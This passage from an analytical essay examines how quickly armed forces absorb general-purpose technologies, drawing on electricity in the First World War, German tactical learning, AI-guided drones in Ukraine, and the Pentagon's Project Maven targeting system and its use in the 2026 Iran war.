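Horowitz's cases are all fairly specific ways of fighting. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect armed forces differently. They took the idea from economists who studied why such technologies take so long to raise productivity. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work. The first industrial dynamo dates from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

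Ding and Dafoe expect a similar pattern in armed forces. The technology improves many activities, from weapons to accounts, and no single improvement accounts for most of the benefit. It also makes the country's factories more productive, so they can supply more weapons. Both effects arrive late because they depend on further inventions, new training and reorganization. Most of the expertise develops outside the military because civilians have far more uses for the technology. Ding and Dafoe conclude that the armed forces with access to a strong civilian industry in that technology benefit most. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis.

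Their history of military electricity supplies these dates:

| Use | First introduced | First used in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval radio | 1900, Britain | 1904–05, Russo-Japanese War | 1914, Britain |
| Aircraft radio | 1916–18 | First World War, with very poor results | 1938, Germany |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s, Britain | 1914–18 | 1914, half of Britain's battle fleet |
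| Electrically powered army machine guns | 1950s, United States | 1960s, Vietnam | 1960s, United States |

Radar relies on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888, but it became important only in the Second World War. The British army founded a corps of electrical and mechanical engineers in 1942, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 members.

Informed people had trouble foreseeing any of this. Popular writers around 1900 expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, the early supporter of telescopic gun sights, was one of the US Navy's leading experts on electricity, but in 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because captains and fleet commanders did not want orders from shore.

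The dates support the claim that the effects were broad and slow, but some individual uses spread in much less than half a century. Naval radio took about 14 years to go from introduction to widespread use and aircraft radio about 20, which is no slower than Trevor Dupuy's estimate for ordinary weapons. Much of the long delay arose because new uses kept appearing, but some early uses spread quickly. The French used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, and other armed forces soon adopted them. A general-purpose technology may therefore take decades to transform a whole army but change one part of it within a few years.

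The choice of examples also affects how long the delay appears. The electric machine gun makes armies look very late to adopt electricity, but an infantryman with a rifle had little reason to want an electric motor. The gun's late arrival may reflect a lack of demand more than difficulty in learning to use electricity.

### Britain, Russia and the submarine

To test the industrial dependency hypothesis, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia before and during the First World War. Russia had adopted some uses of electricity early. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War of the 1850s, and Japan sent a delegation to the Russian mine school in 1877. In 1904 the Russians jammed Japanese naval radio, the first use of electronic warfare. The Russian military also paid for research, trained scientists, bought a lot of electrical equipment and tried to build up a domestic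 industry.

In August 1914, one of the two Russian armies at the battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. Its staff lacked the equipment and training to encrypt messages properly, so the Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders. German forces captured about 100,000 men. Britain, meanwhile, had a global but patchy naval radio network, and went on to break German codes and track German ships by their signals.

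Ding and Dafoe attribute the difference largely to civilian industry. Russia had no leading electrical companies, too few electrical engineers, and no domestic source of important parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off imports, Russian factories could not replace them. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity generation per person until 1930.

But Russia was poorer than Britain in almost every way, and its officers may have been worse at adopting any new technology. Ding and Dafoe therefore checked how Russia did with submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses. If poverty or conservative officers explained Russia's failure with electricity, it should have fallen equally far behind with submarines. It did much better: it had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, its best classes matched foreign ones, and its crews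 fought effectively in the Black Sea. Submarines needed only a fairly small group of specialists, whereas electricity needed competent people throughout the armed forces.

The comparison makes general backwardness a less likely explanation, but it is not a clean test. Submarines ran on batteries under water, so they were partly an application of electricity, the technology Ding and Dafoe compare them with. Russia also depended on Germany for submarine engines, and the war cut off that supply too. A poor country can often maintain a small force of specialists even if it cannot train a whole army, so size and cost could explain part of the difference that Ding and Dafoe attribute to electricity being general-purpose.

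### The prediction for AI

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its most important military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear. They count about forty years from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They expect AI weapons to matter less than many improvements combined in logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing. The advantage should go to countries with many competent AI engineers who can adapt general models to particular jobs, rather than to those with a few star researchers.

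Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that the delay may be getting shorter, since some evidence suggests that later general-purpose technologies raised productivity sooner. AI can also do some of the work of adopting it. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but a language model can write much of the software that connects it to an organization's records. That should reduce the need for engineers, though people still have to change procedures, retrain staff and decide which results to trust. The date of the full effects is therefore much less certain than the claim that they will lag behind the first ones.

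Ding has since extended the argument to whole economies. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries have gained economic power mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries, rather than by inventing them or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and spread machine-based manufacturing more widely. In a 2023 article, he applied the same reasoning to China, which he considers much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. If he is right, comparing two countries' best AI models is a poor way to predict how much either will gain from AI.

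### Two predictions for a language model

Present-day language models are cheap per user and have a very wide range of uses, but an organization that wants more than a better search engine must reorganize extensively. In Horowitz's table they belong with suicide bombing, as a cheap innovation that is hard to absorb. His theory implies that young and flexible organizations will use them well first, and that large, established ones could lose ground despite their money. In a 2018 article, Horowitz added that software spreads easily once written, and that technologies with commercial uses usually spread faster than purely military ones. He also noted that high computing costs could keep some countries out.

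Ding and Dafoe accept that a poor country or small force can acquire AI, but they doubt that this will close the gap with the leaders, just as acquiring one dynamo did not electrify an army. In their account, a small force may become very good at one use, as Russia did with mines, while countries with many engineers pull ahead across hundreds of uses.

The two sides now agree on more than they did. In a 2026 interview with the Texas National Security Review, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz calls AI a general-purpose technology and says it could be in every military system within a decade. That is compatible with Ding and Dafoe's date in the 2050s, because assimilation can take many years after adoption. He also thinks the early period is the most dangerous, because expertise is low. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to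 distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew more judged it better. Ding and Dafoe's advice to spread skills widely may therefore create a temporary risk if a force starts by giving everybody a little training.

Researchers could test the two theories against each other by comparing old and new organizations in the same country, where both can hire from the same pool of engineers. Suppose a five-year-old drone service and a century-old army get the same AI model on the same day. If the drone service reorganizes much sooner, that favors Horowitz. If both make similar progress, and similar forces do much worse in countries where engineers are scarce, that favors Ding and Dafoe. To avoid the problems of the suicide-bombing study, researchers would need to measure flexibility beforehand, for example by how much each organization spends on experiments, and record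 whether each organization wanted to change.

Researchers should also count how many kinds of work each organization uses AI for. If the drone service flies better missions but handles repairs, supplies and intelligence as it did before, its early success fits both theories. Horowitz's theory would gain support if flexible organizations with few engineers nearby did well across most of their work.

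Countries that rely on foreign suppliers offer another test of the industrial dependency hypothesis. A small country might make up for a shortage of engineers by renting models and hiring contractors from abroad. If such countries achieve as much as those with large AI industries, and keep doing so when a supplier withdraws, the hypothesis is probably wrong for AI. If their systems decay once the foreign engineers leave, as happened in Russia with imported transformers, that would support the hypothesis.

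## How much do war and the fear of war shorten the delay?

In Hariri and Wingender's data, countries at war adopted new weapons about two and a half years sooner than they otherwise tended to. Several effects could explain this. An army at war soon finds out which of its methods fail. Danger makes it harder for people inside an army or a government to block an expensive or unwelcome change. A war between two countries also lets other countries see which weapons work. These effects can occur separately, though historians often merge them, and they seem to shorten different parts of the delay.

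### How the German army learned in the trenches

In the summer of 1916 British artillery was killing German soldiers on the Somme faster than Germany could replace them. The German chief of staff, General Erich von Falkenhayn, insisted on holding the foremost trench, which crowded his troops into the area enemy guns could hit most easily. Some staff officers and front-line units already favored a thinner, deeper defense, but Falkenhayn did not encourage them. At the end of August Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg replaced him, and Hindenburg's deputy, General Erich Ludendorff, took up the problem.

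*The Dynamics of Doctrine* (Lupfer, 1981) describes how the German army then gathered information from the front. About a dozen staff officers ran operations for the whole western front, collected reports from units and translated captured documents. General Hermann von Kuhl, chief of staff of an army group, sent officers forward as soon as a battle began and had them answer questionnaires when they returned. He also invited front-line officers to his headquarters, where they were reluctant to speak freely at first. Ludendorff toured the front and told units that he did not want "a favorable report made to order".

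On 1 December 1916 the German high command issued new rules for defense, written mainly by a colonel and a captain. A few outposts would give way under bombardment. The attackers would then advance beyond the support of their own artillery and run into hidden machine guns, and German reserves would counterattack before the attackers could dig in. Because the counterattack had to be fast, local commanders could order it without asking permission. The commander of the forward battalion also controlled any reinforcements sent to him, even if their commander outranked him.

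Schools for senior commanders and staff officers opened in February and March 1917. Nearby units tested the ideas, and the schools took the students' comments seriously. Each field army also trained its own junior officers and sergeants. Colonel Fritz von Lossberg, one of the army's best defensive tacticians, thought the rules gave troops too much freedom to fall back, and Ludendorff circulated his criticism in an official training directive. Ludendorff was less patient with neglect, and two generals lost their commands after they kept their reserves too far from the front near Verdun.

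The rules had their first big test on 9 April 1917, when the British attacked near Arras and the German Sixth Army did badly. Ludendorff telephoned officers who had been in the fighting and decided that the rules were sound but the Sixth Army had not followed them. He sent Lossberg, who moved the reserves forward and improved their coordination with the artillery. When the British attacked again on 14 April, the defense worked almost exactly as the rules described. In five days the Germans had found and corrected a serious mistake that they might not have noticed for years in peacetime.

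The Germans developed their methods of attack in a similar way. In August 1915 Captain Willy Rohr took over an experimental assault unit whose first attack had failed. His men advanced in small groups with grenades, machine guns, mortars and flamethrowers, instead of in a long line of riflemen. Neighboring units asked to learn from him, and he started a one-week course that December. Ludendorff later used units like Rohr's to teach the rest of the army. By 1917 the basic infantry team was about a dozen men, with riflemen protecting a light machine gun.

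In November 1917 the German high command decided to attack in the west the following spring, and in January it issued rules for doing so. The leading groups were to slip past strongpoints and leave them to the troops behind. On 21 March 1918, after a bombardment of only five hours, the Germans took about 140 square miles in a day, more than the 98 square miles the British and French had taken in 140 days on the Somme. But German guns, supplies and reserves could not keep up, and the offensive never permanently broke the Allied front.

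Lupfer counts seven months for the change in defense and four for the change in attack, both measured from the high command's decision to act. The ideas were older. In January 1915 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, had already warned against crowding the front line, and Rohr was training his unit later that year. The change took two to three years from first trials to use across the army. That is far less than the twenty years Trevor Dupuy estimated for absorbing a weapon, but the armies had owned machine guns for decades by then. The change also depended on a crisis that removed Falkenhayn, so feedback was not the only cause.

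### Why the Allies changed more slowly

Britain and France fought in the same battles as Germany, so they had much the same evidence, and they also had the tank. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) concluded that the Allies were willing to add the tank to their equipment but not to change their tactics, while the Germans changed their tactics but missed the tank's importance.

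One reason is that the Allies could repeat their method on a larger scale. After an attack in March 1915, the British decided that heavier bombardment would improve their chances. They fired 1.6 million shells to prepare and support the first assault on the Somme, and 2.7 million before Arras. Germany could not match this, so it had to look for another method. The Allied method also ran on a fixed timetable that left junior officers little to decide. A French officer, Pascal Lucas, wrote after the war that they had lost the taste for initiative.

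The armies also handled the same information differently. A French captain, André Laffargue, led an attack in May 1915 and wrote a pamphlet proposing sudden, deep assaults that bypassed strongpoints. The French army distributed it for information only, and the British did not translate it. The Germans captured a copy in the summer of 1916, translated it at once and issued it to their troops.

In December 1916 France put Robert Nivelle in command. He had won some limited attacks at Verdun and announced, "We have the formula". Fighting had provided plenty of feedback, but his headquarters ignored reports of the new German defense and discouraged criticism. Nivelle kept to his plan even after he learned that the Germans had captured it. The attack failed in April 1917, and parts of the French army mutinied.

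The British struggled mostly to spread what people knew. The historian Robert Foley, in Defence-in-Depth's *Organizational Culture and Learning during the First World War* (2015), says that British officers shared lessons through personal contacts. Some generals held regular conferences or ran good schools and others did not, so tactical knowledge stayed local until near the end of the war. In early 1917, however, the British did issue a common scheme for reorganizing infantry platoons.

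Foley also thinks the informal British system had an advantage. In *Lions Led by Donkeys* (Defence-in-Depth, 2014), he argues that Britain produced the tank because well-connected people on the edge of the fighting, including Winston Churchill, could push a radical idea. The German army was better at spreading a new method but more closed to outsiders. If he is right, an organization that is good at finding new ideas may be poor at teaching them to everybody, and vice versa.

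### What other countries learned from Prussia's rifle

Prussia had used its breech-loading rifle, the needle gun, for about twenty years before its victories over Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866 made other countries rush to copy it. Buyers' confidence in the technology had changed much more than the technology itself. Before 1864, a war minister had to rely on trials and salesmen's claims. In 1866, two large armies fought with different rifles, and the side with the breech-loader won in seven weeks.

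The American Civil War had shown the value of breech-loaders less clearly. HERO notes that the Union bought enough repeating breech-loaders to equip part of its army but fought mostly with muzzle-loaders, so observers could not easily tell how much the new rifles had mattered.

Fear of Prussia may also explain some of the rush. We can't tell from timing alone whether a government was impressed or frightened in 1866. But the breech-loader also spread to states that Prussia could not threaten, which suggests that the demonstration itself had a large effect.

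Armies that watch a war learn what to buy more easily than they learn how to fight. In 1866 France adopted the Chassepot, a breech-loading rifle with a much longer range than Prussia's needle gun, but still lost to Prussia and its German allies in 1870–71. The British made a similar mistake in the winter of 1917–18, when they copied Germany's defensive system from captured documents. According to Lupfer, they did not grasp how much it depended on counterattacks and did not change their training or command enough to make it work. Their Fifth Army was using the system when the Germans broke through on 21 March 1918.

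### What danger paid for

The atomic bomb shows how quickly a country in danger can develop a weapon without feedback from battle, since nobody could try the bomb in combat until it was finished. Physicists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and American leaders came to fear that Germany would build a bomb first. The US Army took over the American bomb project in 1942 and spent about $2 billion on it. American aircraft dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

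HERO argues that the basic ideas behind the tank and the atomic bomb existed before national danger supplied the need and the money to build them. The Austro-Hungarian army had turned down a workable tank in 1911. HERO was certain that the American Congress would not have voted billions for a bomb between the wars, which is a safe guess.

Learning how to use the bomb in a land battle took much longer. HERO found that the United States still had no policy, tactics or doctrine for this when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948. The first serious attempts to adapt the Army came in 1949, and HERO judged that this process had only just begun by 1953. Danger had greatly shortened invention and adoption but had done little to speed up assimilation. The German army's experience suggests that assimilation depends more on feedback than on danger, and countries with the bomb could not get that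 feedback.

### Drones in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has had rapid feedback, mortal danger and an enemy whose successes it can copy. Both armies rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, often straight into the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes their development in detail. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington in March 2025, after dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

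How quickly each side can respond to the other depends on what it has to change. Software can change fastest. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, uses AI to recognize approaching drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings. They then retrain the model and update every station remotely. Copying an enemy's hardware takes weeks, according to CSIS.

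A new kind of guidance takes longer. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that Russia introduced machine vision, software that interprets the camera's picture, on its Lancet-3 attack drones in mid to late 2023. Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision less than a year later, in March 2024, but a demonstration comes well before widespread use.

Manufacturers learn from the front partly through video. In 2022 a group of volunteers, later the defense ministry's Avengers team, trained AI models to spot Russian vehicles on roadside cameras. The models became much less useful when the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine and their vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads. The team switched to drone footage and set common standards for labeling it, because volunteers and companies were sharing the work.

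A drone maker that passes the ministry's checks can now ask for footage that matches its product, for example in altitude and type of camera. It trains its software inside the ministry's system, so the sensitive video does not leave. Some companies also collect data in their own operations at the front. The German firm Quantum Systems donated a few reconnaissance drones in 2022, later opened a factory in Kyiv, and had more than 500 of its systems in Ukraine by early 2025. Learning from this data is much faster than waiting for reports to become a manual, but it works best for problems that a camera can record and an engineer can fix.

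### What AI guidance adds

Jamming is the main reason for putting AI on small drones. A pilot who loses the radio link in the last few hundred meters usually loses the drone. Ukrainian firms sell a module, often smaller than a bar of soap, that contains a chip, software and sometimes a camera. The pilot selects a target, the software locks on to it, and the drone flies the rest of the way without the link. The software used to lock on from about 300 meters away. By early 2025 it could do so from about a kilometer in combat and up to two kilometers in good conditions.

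CSIS says such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Breaking Defense (2025) and others have repeated the estimate, but they all rely on Bondar's study and do not confirm it independently. CSIS also describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which fits only if the old rate was close to 20%. The midpoints of the two ranges give a fivefold gain. CSIS adds that a pilot now needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which implies an old rate of about 12%. These figures are best read as rough estimates from people close to the work, some of whom sell the modules. A "hit" can also mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target, and skilled units may have received the modules first.

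Even a much smaller gain could justify the expense. Let *c* be the price of an ordinary drone, *m* the price of the module, *p*₁ the chance of a hit without guidance and *p*₂ the chance with it. An average hit costs *c*/*p*₁ without the module and (*c* + *m*)/*p*₂ with it, so the module saves money if

*m* < *c*(*p*₂/*p*₁ − 1).

If the module raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, it is worth buying as long as it costs less than four drones. If it only doubles the hit rate, it must cost less than one drone.

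The modules also reduce what the pilot has to learn. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day, whereas flying by hand requires long practice. Part of the skill is now in software that engineers can copy to thousands of drones, which shortens assimilation in a way that was impossible with the tank or the machine gun.

People were still essential in 2025. In June of that year, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine vision could not tell targets apart on their own. Euromaidan Press reported in *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. When Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, they used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but soldiers steered the machines remotely. Ukrainian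 officials also told CSIS that a human should decide whether to strike. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander in chief, expected much of the human role to disappear by 2027.

Few drones had AI guidance at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year.

### Why fast learning does not always give an advantage

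A method can improve quickly in one place and reach the rest of the army slowly. Even the German army prepared only 56 of 192 divisions for the attack of March 1918, because it lacked the time, skilled people and equipment to prepare more. Ukraine approved 140 drone designs in the first nine months of 2024. That variety helps units find out what works, but it probably makes training, repairs and supply harder. Updating software avoids some of these problems, but a brigade still has to learn to coordinate drones with infantry and artillery.

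The enemy also learns. In November 1917 the British surprised the Germans at Cambrai by firing their artillery accurately without the usual ranging shots, which would have given the attack away. Before the following March, a German captain taught a similar technique to about 6,000 officers and sergeants. By August 1918 the Allies were attacking with short bombardments and large numbers of tanks and aircraft, and the exhausted Germans could not stop them. Two armies that both learn quickly may gain little on each other, even as their methods become much deadlier. Ukraine tries to slow Russian copying by encrypting the software in its guidance modules.

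An industry takes longer to build than a training course. Ukrainian firms made about 96% of the drones that their country's forces used in 2024, but that was the third year of the full-scale war, and some private companies had been building reconnaissance drones since Russia first invaded in 2014. Ukraine also depended on foreign electronics, and China had banned the sale of some important components to it. A country that starts with no engineers or suppliers is unlikely to build a drone industry this fast, however much it fears war.

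### Have drones changed war or only its tools?

Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of military tactics, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that new technology had not revolutionized the war in Ukraine. Drones made the battlefield more dangerous, but armies had been adapting to deadlier weapons for more than a century by spreading out, taking cover and combining their forces. He thought the results still looked much like those of earlier wars.

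Drones became far more numerous after he wrote. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who said he saw "only drones" and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. If small, cheap aircraft can watch and attack almost anything near the front, troops have to move, hide and bring up supplies differently, which is a change in method as well as equipment. But CSIS also describes Ukrainian forces using small drones to wear down the defenses around an important target so that artillery could destroy it, which adds a new weapon to an old combination.

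HERO did not count a weapon as assimilated if it had succeeded only in defense. Up to 2025, drones had inflicted heavy losses on advancing troops, but neither army had used them to restore rapid movement. By HERO's standard, drones resembled the machine gun in 1915, which had already changed how soldiers lived and died at the front, though nobody worked out how to attack with it until 1918.

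## How fast are armed forces taking up AI?

In late 2017 American special operations troops in Somalia tried Project Maven software that was supposed to find people and vehicles in drone video. They thought it was useless and disconnected it. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and a later Maven product helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven is unusually well documented, largely because the journalist Katrina Manson did hundreds of interviews for her 2026 book, *Project Maven*.

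### From Somalia to Ukraine

Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran Maven until 2021, wanted AI to search drone video first because American drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. Kraus recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Manson's book, that one of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 for a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, approved Maven in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year.

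The team met that deadline with software that barely worked. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the model processed each frame of video separately, so labels flickered on and off when it detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Maven then sent somebody who understood drone analysis to sit with the users and adjust the display, including whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon. During one raid the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, which impressed even some skeptics, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that these early experiments reduced civilian harm.

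Google, an early supplier, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The data company Palantir then developed the platform now called Maven Smart System. It shows satellite images, drone video, radar and other information on one map and marks possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or guns that could hit it and request approval. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

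The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which developers changed the software and soldiers then used it in an exercise, sometimes with live ammunition. When soldiers noticed that a model performed worse in different weather, they worked with its developers to improve it. The corps commander judged progress by how efficiently the unit handled targets rather than by the usual software milestones. Probasco calls the result "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". The US Navy linked its war games to its fleet exercises in a similar cycle in the 1920s, but the Army's cycle ran about four times as fast.

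After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent staff to Europe, where they found that Maven's models failed on images of snow or tanks. Companies retrained the models overnight, partly on images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. By May the corps was regularly sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Maven had taken about four and a half years to go from its first field trial to regular use in a major war.

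### Where the figures come from

The best-known claim about Maven is that staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day without it, about 1,000 once it had computer vision (software that identifies objects in images), and about 5,000 once it had Claude, Anthropic's language model. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces both gains to one anonymous official in Manson's book. The official worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run much of Maven. GZERO Media (2026) and others have repeated the numbers without independently confirming them.

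The figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who gave it at a conference, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. He said the campaign had "leveraged" Maven, which does not mean that the system found every target.

| Figure | Original source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100, then 1,000, then 5,000 a day | Anonymous official, in Manson's book | Targets that staff can process |
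| 70 a day, with a record of 267 | Manson's book | Locations sent to Ukraine in 2022 |
| About 20 people matching more than 2,000 | Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps | Staff in a targeting team, in exercises |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | US Central Command | Targets struck in Iran |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Cameron Stanley | Targets struck in Iran |

Processing a target is different from striking it. American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day over the 38 days, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. At 5,000 a day, staff could have processed the whole campaign's targets in less than three days, so something else must have limited the pace of strikes for most of the war, such as the supply of aircraft and bombs, the time needed for approval or a shortage of worthwhile targets. The official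 was also almost certainly describing earlier work, because Manson's book came out within weeks of the war's start.

CSIS says that 1,000 strikes in a day was ten times what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), which quotes the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying the opening assault was nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. If he is right, the US military managed about half as much 23 years earlier without this kind of AI. But its 2003 team for urgent targets, which Probasco says many consider the most efficient in American history, had more than 2,000 staff, while the 18th Airborne Corps matched that team's performance in exercises with about 20. Maven's clearest benefit is therefore that targeting needs far fewer people, and its effect on the number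 of strikes is much less certain.

### A better model or years of preparation?

Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. By then, Maven had been in development for seven years, and soldiers had been practicing with it for four. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson says that language models speed up the steps around a decision. They can answer questions in ordinary language, look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections and suggest courses of action, but Claude does not find targets in images. These uses depend on having the information in one place. Cukor said that before such systems existed, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

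If a model can speed up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k*, the work as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, with 97 spent gathering data and three analyzing it. A model that makes the analysis five times as fast saves 2.4 hours, so the staff finish the job about 2.5% faster. If a shared platform has already cut the gathering to one hour, the job takes four hours, and the same model reduces it to 1.6, making the staff two and a half times as fast. To make the whole job five times as fast, the model would have to speed up more than 80% of the remaining work.

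If the official's fivefold figure is roughly right, the platform must already have removed most of the gathering. It makes little sense to divide the credit between Claude and the earlier preparation, because each multiplies the value of the other. But the preparation took much longer, and it explains why a new model could make such a difference within about a year. Cukor probably did not mean his percentages literally, and a current language model can write much of the software that connects databases, so an armed force starting today might need far less than seven years.

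A political dispute may provide better evidence. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. If Maven runs just as fast on another company's model, Claude was not essential, though some capable language model may have been. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in the spring that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work, which suggests preparation matters a great deal.

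### Does faster targeting count as assimilation?

By the standard HERO set in 1964, a force has assimilated a weapon only if it consistently succeeds in attack with it and has a doctrine for combining it with other weapons. Maven has changed how targeting staffs are organized. It put intelligence officers and the people who order strikes on the same platform and let a team of 20 do the work of thousands. Manson found that humans took part at six points in the targeting process. In 2023 and 2024, computers were taking over three of these points, and at one of the six a human was becoming more of a supervisor.

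But Probasco says Maven helps soldiers decide faster "under accepted army doctrine and decision workflow". American forces still find, approve and bomb targets much as they did before. In this respect Maven resembles continuous-aim gunfire more than the aircraft carrier.

Effective use also requires accuracy. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Maven identified 60% of objects correctly in the 18th Airborne Corps's 2024 evaluations, compared with 84% for human analysts. The Pentagon has published nothing newer, so outsiders cannot tell whether Maven has caught up with the analysts. People are supposed to catch the errors, but Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, each member of a 20-person team would have 72 seconds per decision if they split the work and did nothing else. One officer told Manson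 about approving the software's suggestions in a rapid rhythm.

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific error by an AI model. Faster processing does not help when the information is years old. Maven was meant to connect such databases, so the strike suggests that this work was unfinished.

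Nine months later the war had no clear winner. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This shows that the Pentagon has not yet found a way to turn faster targeting into success in a campaign, which is closer to what HERO meant. It does not prove that the military uses Maven badly, because a well-run targeting staff can serve a poor strategy.

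American targeting staffs seem to have largely assimilated Maven by 2026, about eight years after the first field trial, if later accuracy figures are acceptable. That is well under HERO's twenty years. But a targeting staff is a small part of an armed force, and scholars have studied Maven because it succeeded.

### More users, but the same office work

The number of Maven users has grown steadily. The agency in charge counted 20,000 in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, and linked the increase to the war. But the number had been doubling every six months before the war, and at that rate would have reached about 126,000 by September.

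The war had a much clearer effect on how heavily people used the system. According to Breaking Defense, use on classified networks rose 89% in a month, and the peak number of tokens per day rose about 45-fold, to about 20 billion. CSIS estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users in the spring. That works out to about 250,000 tokens per user on the peak day, about as many as a heavy user of AI programming tools uses in a day. Much of this use was therefore probably automated processing, not people typing questions.

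Office work has changed less. Emil Michael said that 80,000 Pentagon staff were using commercial AI tools by December 2025. Rogelberg (2026) reported in June that fewer than half of the department's employees used AI and that nobody was sure whether the work they produced with it was any good. Action officers write the Pentagon's papers and briefings and get other offices to agree to them. Canter (2026), who has been one, says in *Automating the Action Officer* that they perform essentially the same duties as their predecessors in 1996 or 1956. He argues that tools for much of this work exist, but that the department has no shared idea of which parts to automate.

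Part of the reason is that a briefing paper passes through many offices. If a chatbot cuts the drafting from two days to an hour but five other offices still take a week each to comment, the paper arrives barely any sooner. Canter also warns that offices that automate at different rates will fall out of sync. A policy office rarely learns whether its paper was any good, whereas a targeting team has one commander, a count of targets handled and regular exercises, so it soon finds out whether a new method works. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* puts more of the blame on caution, and argues that treating AI as something that needs more research holds back uses such as writing contracts in hours instead of weeks.

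Supply planning is in between. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the department now uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budget data. But Stanley said in September that the military was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply data, from factories to the front, to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. Seven months of fighting exposed this problem, whereas the military had practiced targeting in exercises for five years before the war.

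### Steckler's eight barriers

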